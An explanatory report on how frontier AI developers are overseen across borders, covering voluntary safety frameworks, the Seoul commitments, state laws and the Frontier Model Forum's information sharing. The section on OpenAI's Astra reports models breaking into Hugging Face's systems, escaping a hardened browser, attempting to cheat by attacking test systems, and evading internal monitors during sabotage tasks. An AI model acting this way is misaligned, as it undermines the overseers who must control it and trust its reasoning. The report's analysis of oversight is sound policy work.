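# Cross-border oversight of frontier AI developers through overlapping public and private arrangements

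## What oversight of an AI developer consists of

Frontier developers are companies that train some of the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Such a model can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts without separate training for each job, and the same abilities can help someone break into a computer network. Governments therefore want to know how these companies test their models, protect them from theft and respond when something goes wrong. Oversight comes from a loose collection of company promises, industry groups, testing agreements and laws. Each provides only part of it, and no international body has authority over the companies or these arrangements.

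### The developers and their home countries

As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest publicly available models. All three are American, although Google runs its main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, from London. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) also train large models in the United States. The leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, are some months behind. They release many of their models as open weights, so anyone can download a model's parameters and run it on their own machines. Mistral, a European developer, is based in Paris.

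*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a research agenda for political scientists, described AI development as concentrated in a few corporations in the United States, China and Europe, and warned that its long-term consequences would be global. That concentration has changed little since. The root of the oversight problem is that a company's home country, where it has its offices and does most of its work, has far more power over it than the countries where people use its models or are harmed by them.

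Suppose a company in San Francisco trains a model in a Texas data centre and sells access to it over the internet. A customer in Brazil uses the model to break into the records of a hospital in Kenya. American authorities can question the company's executives and search its offices. Brazilian police can arrest the customer. If the company also sells in Europe, European regulators can fine it there. Kenya's government can ask for the company's test results but has little means of forcing the company to hand them over, and closing the Kenyan market would cost the company almost nothing. If the company releases the model's weights openly, even its home country loses some control, because the company cannot recall copies that other people have already downloaded.

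A single large market might be able to set rules for everyone. Anu Bradford, a specialist in international trade, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the influence of EU law on companies and governments elsewhere. EU officials hope the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, will have this effect. In *The AI Governance Arms Race*, Csernatoni (2024) was uncertain whether it would, partly because China was already setting influential standards of its own. Even a company that follows European rules worldwide may send its reports only to European officials. Rules that apply when a company sells a model in Europe also have less effect on a model it never sells there.

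### Five tasks

The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal study how states, firms and campaign groups regulate business across borders. *The Governance Triangle* (Abbott and Snidal, 2009) divides regulation into five stages: putting a problem on the agenda, negotiating a rule, getting companies to implement it, monitoring them, and enforcing the rule. A companion article, *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, lists the functions of a domestic regulator in similar terms, but separates judging compliance from imposing sanctions.

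The stages follow a rule from its creation onward. Oversight of a developer needs a slightly different list, based on what an overseer must be able to do. Agenda-setting and negotiation become one task because both end in a rule. Implementation is left off the list because the developer does most of it, and the overseer checks whether the developer has done it. Monitoring has to be split into separate tasks because of who holds the evidence.

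| Oversight task | Stage of regulation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Set rules | Agenda-setting and negotiation | Decide that developers must test a model for help with biological weapons before release |
| Obtain information | Monitoring | Receive the developer's account of those tests |
| Test claims | Monitoring | Run independent tests on the model, or send auditors to check the records |
| Learn of incidents | Monitoring | Hear promptly that someone has stolen the model |
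| Compel change | Enforcement | Make the developer repair or withdraw the model |

In many industries, an inspector can collect a good deal of evidence without the company's help, for example by sampling a river downstream of a chemical plant. But an AI developer holds nearly all the evidence itself, including training records, unreleased versions of the model and logs of what the model did. An overseer who receives a safety report learns only what the company found and chose to write down. Testing the report's claims requires computing power, access to the model, and specialists who know where to look.

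Certification by an outsider is no substitute for adequate oversight if the outsider inspects poorly. In 2012, a fire killed more than 250 people in a Karachi garment factory that private auditors had certified weeks earlier.

Overseers need a separate way to learn about incidents, because a report filed before a model's release cannot describe what happens afterward, such as a theft of the model or an unexpected action by an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks on its own, with access to other software). The company may be the only party that knows about an incident. The overseer will then learn of it from the press, if at all, unless the company has a duty to report it, employees have a protected way to do so, or the overseer has some independent means of detection.

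Compelling change covers both the finding that a company has broken a rule and the consequences that follow. Fines count only to the extent that they change what the company does, so an overseer has not done its job if a developer pays a fine and carries on as before.

### Voluntary and binding rules

A public authority can legally enforce a binding rule against a company. A company that breaks a voluntary rule risks embarrassment, lost customers and the anger of any government that asked for the promise. The line between the two is not sharp. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues) treats legal character as a matter of degree with three components: obligation (whether the parties have a legal duty), precision (how exactly the rule describes the required conduct) and delegation (how much power the parties give a third party to interpret and apply the rule).

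An arrangement can be strong on one component and weak on another. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU, produced the first binding treaty on AI. The treaty creates obligations for states, but Csernatoni observed that it has no robust mechanism for reporting on compliance or enforcing it. A technical testing standard, by contrast, can be very precise but entirely optional.

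Voluntary rules also differ in how well they hold up when firms are competing. Abbott and Snidal contrast technical standards with regulatory ones. When manufacturers agree on the dimensions of a shipping container, each gains by matching the others, so the standard needs little enforcement. Regulatory standards address a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the firms may be better off if everyone complies, but each does better still by breaking the rules while its rivals comply. A promise to hold back a dangerous model creates the same incentive. A developer that keeps the promise loses time and customers to one that breaks it, so developers have the most reason to break it when competition is strongest.

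Voluntary rules are still useful. Journalists, investors and employees can hold a company to a promise it has published, and in the United States a false public statement about a product can break consumer-protection law. A law can also rely on a voluntary document. Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, for example, is voluntary, but it gives companies a convenient way to show that they comply with AI Act duties that apply whether or not they sign.

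Oversight of an AI developer depends heavily on what the company discloses. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises a closed discussion in which officials and experts described transparency as the foundation that makes voluntary frameworks work. Participants cited Anthropic's Mythos model as a reminder of how heavily such frameworks rely on companies continuing to share information. These are the opinions of unnamed participants and are not based on measurement, but the reasoning is hard to fault, because if nobody can require a company to provide evidence, oversight lasts only as long as the company is willing to provide it.

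### Overseeing a model and overseeing a company

An overseer can apply all five tasks to a model or to the company that develops it. Aviation authorities both certify an aircraft's design and separately approve its manufacturer, because a sound design gives little assurance if the factory skips its own checks.

Overseeing a model means checking what a particular version can do and how well its safeguards hold. The findings become outdated quickly because developers update models after release, connect them to new tools and increase the computing power they use on each task, and any of these changes can alter a test result. Overseeing a company means checking who decides whether a model is safe enough, whether those people can say no, how well the company protects its models from theft, and what it does with models it has not released. This includes internal deployment, which is the use of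 a model inside the company, for instance to write code or carry out AI research. Testers who see only models intended for public release may never examine the company's most capable model.

Conversely, an auditor can confirm that a company held every meeting and signed every form its policy requires without learning anything about whether the model will help a stranger make a weapon.

Legislators have to choose whether to base duties on the model or on the developer. Under the AI Act, the heaviest duties for general-purpose AI fall on providers of a "model with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. California's law on frontier AI classifies developers by the computing power they use in training and, for its fuller duties, by their revenue. The choice determines which companies are covered, since a company can meet one definition but not the other.

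### A regime complex

International lawyers and political scientists use the term "regime complex" when many institutions govern a subject and none controls it. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) defines it as "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". Different groups of participants create the institutions in different places. Their rules partly overlap, and no agreed ranking determines which rule applies when two conflict.

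Their example is the ownership of seeds, plant extracts and plant genes. For most of history anyone could take a cutting and use it. During the twentieth century commercial breeding, and later biotechnology, made plant genes valuable, and companies and governments began to claim them as property. No single negotiation settled the new rules. Raustiala and Victor count five international regimes with a share in them:

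- a 1961 convention, known as UPOV, that protects the rights of plant breeders;
- agreements under the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization;
- CGIAR, a network of crop research centres that holds large seed collections;
- the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS;
- the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity.

When a gene from a rainforest flower leads to a cancer drug, the TRIPS agreement sets minimum standards of protection for the drug company's invention. The Convention on Biological Diversity promotes sharing the proceeds with the country where the flower grew. Both agreements apply, and neither outranks the other.

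Raustiala and Victor expected that in any regime complex, existing rules would constrain new ones, and governments and companies would choose whichever forum suited them best. They also expected that contradictions would appear at the boundaries between institutions, and that negotiators, unable to fix them all in advance, would write broad rules and leave their meaning to be worked out in practice.

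AI oversight fits the definition loosely. Most of the plant regimes rest on agreements between states, whereas companies created several of the arrangements for AI, and much of the binding law is domestic. Raustiala and Victor did allow for national rules in powerful jurisdictions, especially the United States and the EU. Abbott and Snidal studied private arrangements, in the form of voluntary schemes on labour, human rights and the environment. These schemes multiplied because treaties and intergovernmental organisations had failed to regulate international business adequately. Abbott and Snidal argue that such schemes work best when states steer and support them, which they call orchestration, and that states were doing too little of it. Scholars disagree over whether such overlap between arrangements helps or harms.

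### The arrangements from 2023 to 2026

AI policy instruments have multiplied. Tanner and colleagues describe a scheme that sorts them into layers by how abstract they are, and it grew from eight layers in 2020 to fifteen in 2025. Most of these instruments concern AI in general. The ones that bear most directly on frontier developers appeared in roughly this order.

- July 2023: Seven American companies gave the White House voluntary commitments on testing and security. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and the exchange of information.
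- August 2023: China's rules on generative AI services took effect. Companies whose public services can sway opinion must assess their security and register with the authorities.
- November 2023: At a summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Britain launched what is now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models. The United States announced a counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
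- May 2024: At the next summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when it finds them.
- August 2024: The EU's AI Act entered into force, with its duties to follow in stages. Anthropic and OpenAI signed access agreements with the American institute, which let it test their models before and after release.
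- December 2024: Seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments through an industry alliance.
- July and August 2025: The European Commission published the code of practice, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply.
- September 2025: California's governor signed the state's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025.
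- August 2026: The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, including by fines. Its AI Office does the supervising.

By December 2026 the list still contained no treaty that places duties directly on frontier developers.

### Three questions for each arrangement

A long list of arrangements can look like thorough oversight even when several do the same easy task and none does a hard one. To find out, a reader can check which of the five tasks each arrangement performs, which developers it covers, and who sees the result.

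Identifying the tasks that an oversight instrument or institution performs requires looking at what it does in practice. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues pointed out that an instrument's actual function may differ from its intended one, and that institutions change roles over time. For example, a safety institute might begin by scanning for distant risks and drift towards enforcement. A legal power to inspect does not yet serve any oversight task if officials have never used it and lack the staff to do so.

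Coverage matters because there are few developers. If an arrangement covers nine companies out of ten and the tenth releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a person with bad intentions will use that model.

Whether oversight crosses a border depends on who receives the results. When a government institute tests a model and reports in confidence to the developer and its own ministers, one state has tested a claim. The Kenyan hospital's government and other regulators learn nothing unless the institute or the developer passes the findings on.

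## The safety frameworks companies promised at Seoul

The sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks. The commitments are the closest thing to a common rule for frontier developers in different countries, although each company writes its own framework.

### What the companies promised

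AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, holds a copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text's eight numbered paragraphs describe roughly the following procedure.

1. The company assesses a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds, which are levels of severe risk that it would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards, and monitors how close its models are to them.
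3. It explains which safeguards will keep the risk below the thresholds, including protection against theft of unreleased model weights.
4. It sets out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard can bring the risk down far enough, it will not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. It gives named roles inside the company the responsibility and resources to carry this out.
6. It publishes an account of how it is keeping the commitments, and explains how outsiders take part, "if at all".

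Each company sets its own thresholds, decides whether a model has reached one, and assesses whether its safeguards are good enough. It can withhold information from the public if publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, but it should share that information with "trusted actors", including its home government. Britain and South Korea announced the commitments, but neither is home to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the text gives them no particular claim to those companies' details.

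Companies can also change their approach as the science develops, provided they publicly explain why. The text names no body to judge whether a company has kept its word, and it contains no provision for incident reports or penalties.

### Who signed and who published

Nine of the first sixteen signatories were American, and only one, Zhipu (now Z.ai), was Chinese. Four more joined later, two American (Magic and Nvidia) and two Chinese (01.AI and MiniMax). The British government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) dates the last additions to 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit.

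Many signatories missed the deadline or met it only in part. The Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' promises, found that most of the original sixteen, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept their commitments, according to a press release in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). METR (2025), a research organisation that studies and tests frontier models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks by March 2025 and still twelve in December. The table groups the twenty signatories by home country, following the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

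| Home country | Published a framework | Had not published one |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
| China | None | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere | None |
| France | None | Mistral |

IBM published a summary of its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR did not count either as a framework for severe risks.

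The latest full count is still twelve companies with published frameworks. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, gives a partial update by grading nine developers on evidence collected up to June 2026. Mistral and Zhipu still had no published framework, and neither did Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed. In late 2025, none of the three Chinese signatories had published one, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that five of the eight companies without a framework came from elsewhere, so the problem was not specific to China. The missing Chinese frameworks still reduce coverage more than those missing from IBM or Samsung, because China has the strongest developers outside the United States.

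### What the frameworks contain

METR proposed frameworks of this kind in 2023, before the Seoul summit, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that existed by the end of 2025. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy. Eleven deal with the theft of model weights. Nine define capability thresholds, and nine state conditions under which the company would hold back a release.

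Only eight of the frameworks specified when the company would stop developing a model. Those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI contained no such condition, although all four had promised at Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they could not control. The missing capability thresholds are easier to excuse, because the Seoul text lets a company define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimated risk.

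Most frameworks cover three dangers: AI that helps with biological weapons, AI that helps with cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Cohere's instead concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, and barely covers the catastrophes that the other companies address.

Even when two companies address the same danger, their labels differ. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. Microsoft uses "Critical" for a model that significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to do much the same thing. Publication lets a regulator in a third country read both documents, but the regulator must work out what each rating means before comparing them.

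### One framework in use: OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its safety framework for the first time to a model that might have reached the framework's highest threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

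Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. A High model needs strong safeguards before release. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must, under the framework, "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

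OpenAI first runs automated tests on a model. Staff compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, which can ask for deeper tests by human experts. If the group finds that the model has crossed a threshold, it reviews a second report on the safeguards and recommends whether to release the model. The chief executive or a designee then decides. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

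On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model, Astra, had Critical cyber capabilities. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and extended its monitoring of the model's actions and written reasoning. Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Astra was one reason, and another was that other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

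OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, and *Path to Astra* (2026) laid out the company's evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had already seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent ones. During this second test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

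The safeguards had improved too. In OpenAI's tests of whether a model could be tricked into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks with an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. The company concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and began a staged release on 3 September. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that only a small group of trusted testers would get the strongest cyber capabilities.

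OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged a remaining weakness. Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks when testers told it to. The release depended partly on those monitors as a safeguard.

The framework clearly affected what OpenAI did. The company delayed training, and it estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitored. But OpenAI kept discretion at almost every stage, most of all over the instruction to halt. The framework contains no standard for safeguards at the Critical level. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level, and on 18 August 2026 it still described the update as future work. Smaller-scale training continued after the two-week pause, and the largest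 run restarted on 28 August, four days before OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical. OpenAI can reasonably answer that it had strengthened its safeguards by then, but without a Critical standard, outsiders cannot check whether those safeguards were sufficient under the framework.

The same difficulty affects the release decision. The document gives no way to tell whether a refusal rate of 91.5% sufficiently minimizes a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, argued well before Astra that the framework's sections on safeguards mostly give no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI's leadership also appoints the Safety Advisory Group and can decide without it. Outside experts test a model's capabilities only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and such testing is "available and feasible".

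### What the scoring studies found

In December 2025 researchers scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%.

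That last figure is the most useful. It is three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their competitors, without waiting for new science. The low scores are harder to interpret. The researchers accepted that low scores may be natural in a field so much younger than aviation. The method also measures only what a document commits a company to, so a careless company with a thorough document scores higher than a careful company with a thin one. Anthropic has since replaced its framework, which ranked first. Still, the researchers' main complaint was that vague commitments make it hard to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it has kept its promises, and that fits the Astra case closely.

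The Future of Life Institute's index relies on expert judgement instead. A panel of seven gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C- and xAI's a D. The reviewers' findings on xAI show that a company's own account can be unreliable. In a survey for the institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), xAI reported that it had put most of its framework into practice. In July 2026 the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision.

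Researchers have studied compliance more systematically for an older set of promises, the voluntary commitments companies made to the White House from July 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to sixteen companies. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%.

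Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Some of those zeros mean little, because a company may have good reason to keep quiet about its security and several signatories do not mainly develop their own models. Wang and colleagues acknowledged both points, and noted that most of the commitments never required companies to publish evidence. Their study therefore measures disclosure more directly than compliance.

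The full version of *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) adds that the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten averaged 40.7%. Membership may not explain the difference, because the six were also among the first to sign and include the leading developers, to whom the commitments were best suited.

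### How the frameworks changed in 2025 and 2026

Companies often revise their safety frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, five of them from 2026. Many revisions tighten some rules and loosen others.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision made AI self-improvement a tracked category. It also required the company to have safeguards against misaligned models, which act against their developer's intentions, before deploying a model with High cyber capabilities internally at large scale. The revision dropped persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of subjects for further research.

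The same revision allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are substantial, but OpenAI alone decides whether it has met them.

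Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, and that commitment did not depend on what anyone else did. The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from a more ambitious list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, justifies this by arguing that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

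Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model, roughly one that could automate AI research, in two situations. In the first, Anthropic is clearly ahead and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a good case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has to match them. The policy contains no firm promise for the situation where one would be most valuable, when several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause in that case.

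The rewrite also added duties. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report covering its released models and the riskiest of those it uses only internally. Each year, a third party checks whether the company has followed its main procedures. Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, requests a review. Smaller changes followed. Since July, Anthropic has had to disclose when it redacts a report, but it now has to show the full version to only 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance could read it.

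Supporters of such policies have mixed feelings about the change. In the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of the people who developed the idea with METR recalled that an early goal was to make companies work urgently on safeguards by having them declare in advance that certain models would be unsafe to train without them. A conditional promise puts less pressure on a company to finish that work. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, welcomed the extra transparency but noted that it still relies largely on the company's own reporting. GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to promises that Anthropic would not keep, but worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

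Some evidence supports that worry. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. OpenAI's clause about competitors came first, however, so Anthropic did not start the trend. Google DeepMind had meanwhile extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment.

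Under the Seoul text, a company that cannot control a model's risks must not develop or deploy it, regardless of what competitors do. The text allows companies to change their approaches if they explain the changes, and Anthropic explained its changes at length. It is debatable whether a conditional promise still satisfies the original one, and no institution has the authority to decide.

### Unchecked promises and later laws

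The main criticism of the Seoul commitments is that nobody checks whether companies comply. Wang and colleagues found the same flaw in the White House commitments, for which the government had set up no way to monitor companies or inform the public. After Seoul, METR, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute took on the job, but none of them can demand a document or inspect a company. They can tell that Mistral has published no framework, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate on 28 August. Anthropic itself now writes that its industry recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

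Defenders reply that publication gave legislators something to adopt, and the record supports them. California's law requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that includes thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the EU's code of practice calls for measurable tiers of risk. Both provisions closely resemble what companies were already publishing. The Seoul summit was only partly responsible, since Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks in 2023, but it spread the practice to companies that had none.

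Making a company's safety framework legally binding gives the company a reason to write it vaguely, because precise commitments are easier to break. Companies can also put their legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to show how it meets the Californian and European requirements, and left practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its policy. The commitments that go furthest may therefore stay in the documents that companies can most easily rewrite.

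## Industry bodies and what they share

Rival developers understand one another's safety problems better than most outsiders do, and they often run into the same weaknesses at about the same time. Since 2023 the leading American companies have used the Frontier Model Forum to share information about these problems. In 2026 three of them began planning a second body, which would set standards and might check whether companies meet them.

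### The Frontier Model Forum

Amazon and Meta have joined the Frontier Model Forum's four founding companies since its launch. The Forum falls under section 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce. Organisations in this category may lobby, but according to the Forum's *Our mission*, it does not. Members' fees pay for its work, which is to write guidance on good practice, support safety research and help companies exchange information.

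Executive director Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum under a board with one employee from each member company. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists the board members' job titles, and most of them work in policy or public affairs. In *Our purpose*, the announcement that launched the Forum, the founders also promised an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds, but the annual report does not mention one.

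The Forum is small, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The four founding companies and several philanthropies fund a separate $12 million AI Safety Fund. It gave $4 million to twelve recipients in its first round of grants and more than $5.2 million to eleven in its second. One grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. Developers and regulators can use it to judge whether a model could help someone carry out dangerous laboratory work. The Forum helps pay for tests, but each company decides when to run them on its own models and what to do about the results.

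Some of the Frontier Model Forum's guidance could make companies' findings easier to compare. In late 2026 the Forum published a method for rating jailbreaks, which are repeatable techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes four scores: how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's capabilities, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The Forum still has to find out whether different assessors rate the same jailbreak similarly, and it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

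All six members of the Forum are American companies. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), given to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. When the Forum released the jailbreak ratings, executives from five of the companies praised them. No one from Meta did, but the announcement mentions no change in membership.

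SpaceX's AI division (xAI), Nvidia, Mistral, Cohere and every Chinese developer are outside the Frontier Model Forum. At least some of them would meet its technical requirement, because the Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms everything that has been in wide use for at least a year, and the best Chinese models are only some months behind the American ones. The safety criteria are a bigger obstacle. The 2024 version of the Forum's *Membership* required a company to publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of its models, and to show that its safety reviews could delay or suspend a release. The publication rule would exclude DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, which have no published safety framework, but not xAI, which has one.

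### The information-sharing agreement

In March 2025 all six members signed an agreement to share information about risks specific to frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, such as a jailbreak, or a way to corrupt its training data.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including who is behind them and what methods they use.
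- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, advanced cyberattacks or a model's capacity to act on its own.

The agreement also limits what a company can do with the information it receives. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses: detecting threats, monitoring for misuse, fixing the company's own vulnerabilities, strengthening its safeguards, evaluating its models, preparing for incidents, doing safety research, writing internal safety policies, and training models more safely. Suppose Google finds a set of prompts that makes several companies' models explain how to grow a dangerous virus. If Google sent the prompts to Anthropic, Anthropic could try them on its own model and train the model to refuse, but it could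 not use Google's message to plan a competing product.

Competition law is one reason for these limits. When rivals tell each other what their unreleased models can do, they may also reveal what they are about to sell, and regulators can treat such exchanges as collusion. Companies also want to protect trade secrets. The Forum has built legal and technical arrangements to deal with both problems but has given few details of how they work. Some legal doubt remains, and Meserole told Congress that companies need clear guidance on which security information they can share under antitrust and export-control law.

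In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum gave its fullest account of what members had exchanged. According to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, they had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had used some of this material to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. Before the agreement, it had already arranged for researchers at other companies to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic published and about OpenAI's reports on malicious users. In May it added that the exchange had led to concrete safety improvements at member companies.

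These claims are plausible, since a company loses little by warning a rival about a flaw they both have, but outsiders cannot check them. The Forum has not described any repair that resulted from the exchange or said how many warnings members have sent. It has not published the agreement either, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly a member should pass on a warning, who checks that recipients keep to the permitted uses, or what happens if they do not. The Forum calls the sharing voluntary, so a company could apparently keep its most alarming discovery to itself without breaking the agreement.

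There is a good argument for some of this secrecy. A public description of a working jailbreak would help attackers, and companies share less when they expect to be fined for what they disclose. In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum therefore separates voluntary information sharing from formal incident reports to an authority, and recommends that taking part in the sharing should not trigger a duty to report. It argues that near misses and early warning signs belong in the voluntary channel.

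That division works only if governments learn about serious events some other way, through mandatory incident reports or their own contacts with the companies. Otherwise six companies could know about a danger that no regulator has heard of. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how it might share information with governments. Several members had their own voluntary channels to CAISI, the US government's testing centre, but those don't help officials in countries such as Kenya or Brazil. The Forum also planned a trial with frontier developers outside its membership. Until the Forum includes them, a warning about a flaw common to many models may reach OpenAI and Meta but not Mistral.

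### Cooperation against model copying

Members have also used the Forum against companies that distil a competitor's model without permission. Distillation means training one AI model on another model's answers, and developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported in early 2026 that Chinese companies had distilled their models. In Senate testimony that April, Toner (2026) described Anthropic's report as the most detailed. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions with its models. Those figures measure activity that Anthropic judged to be distillation, not how much the Chinese models improved as a result.

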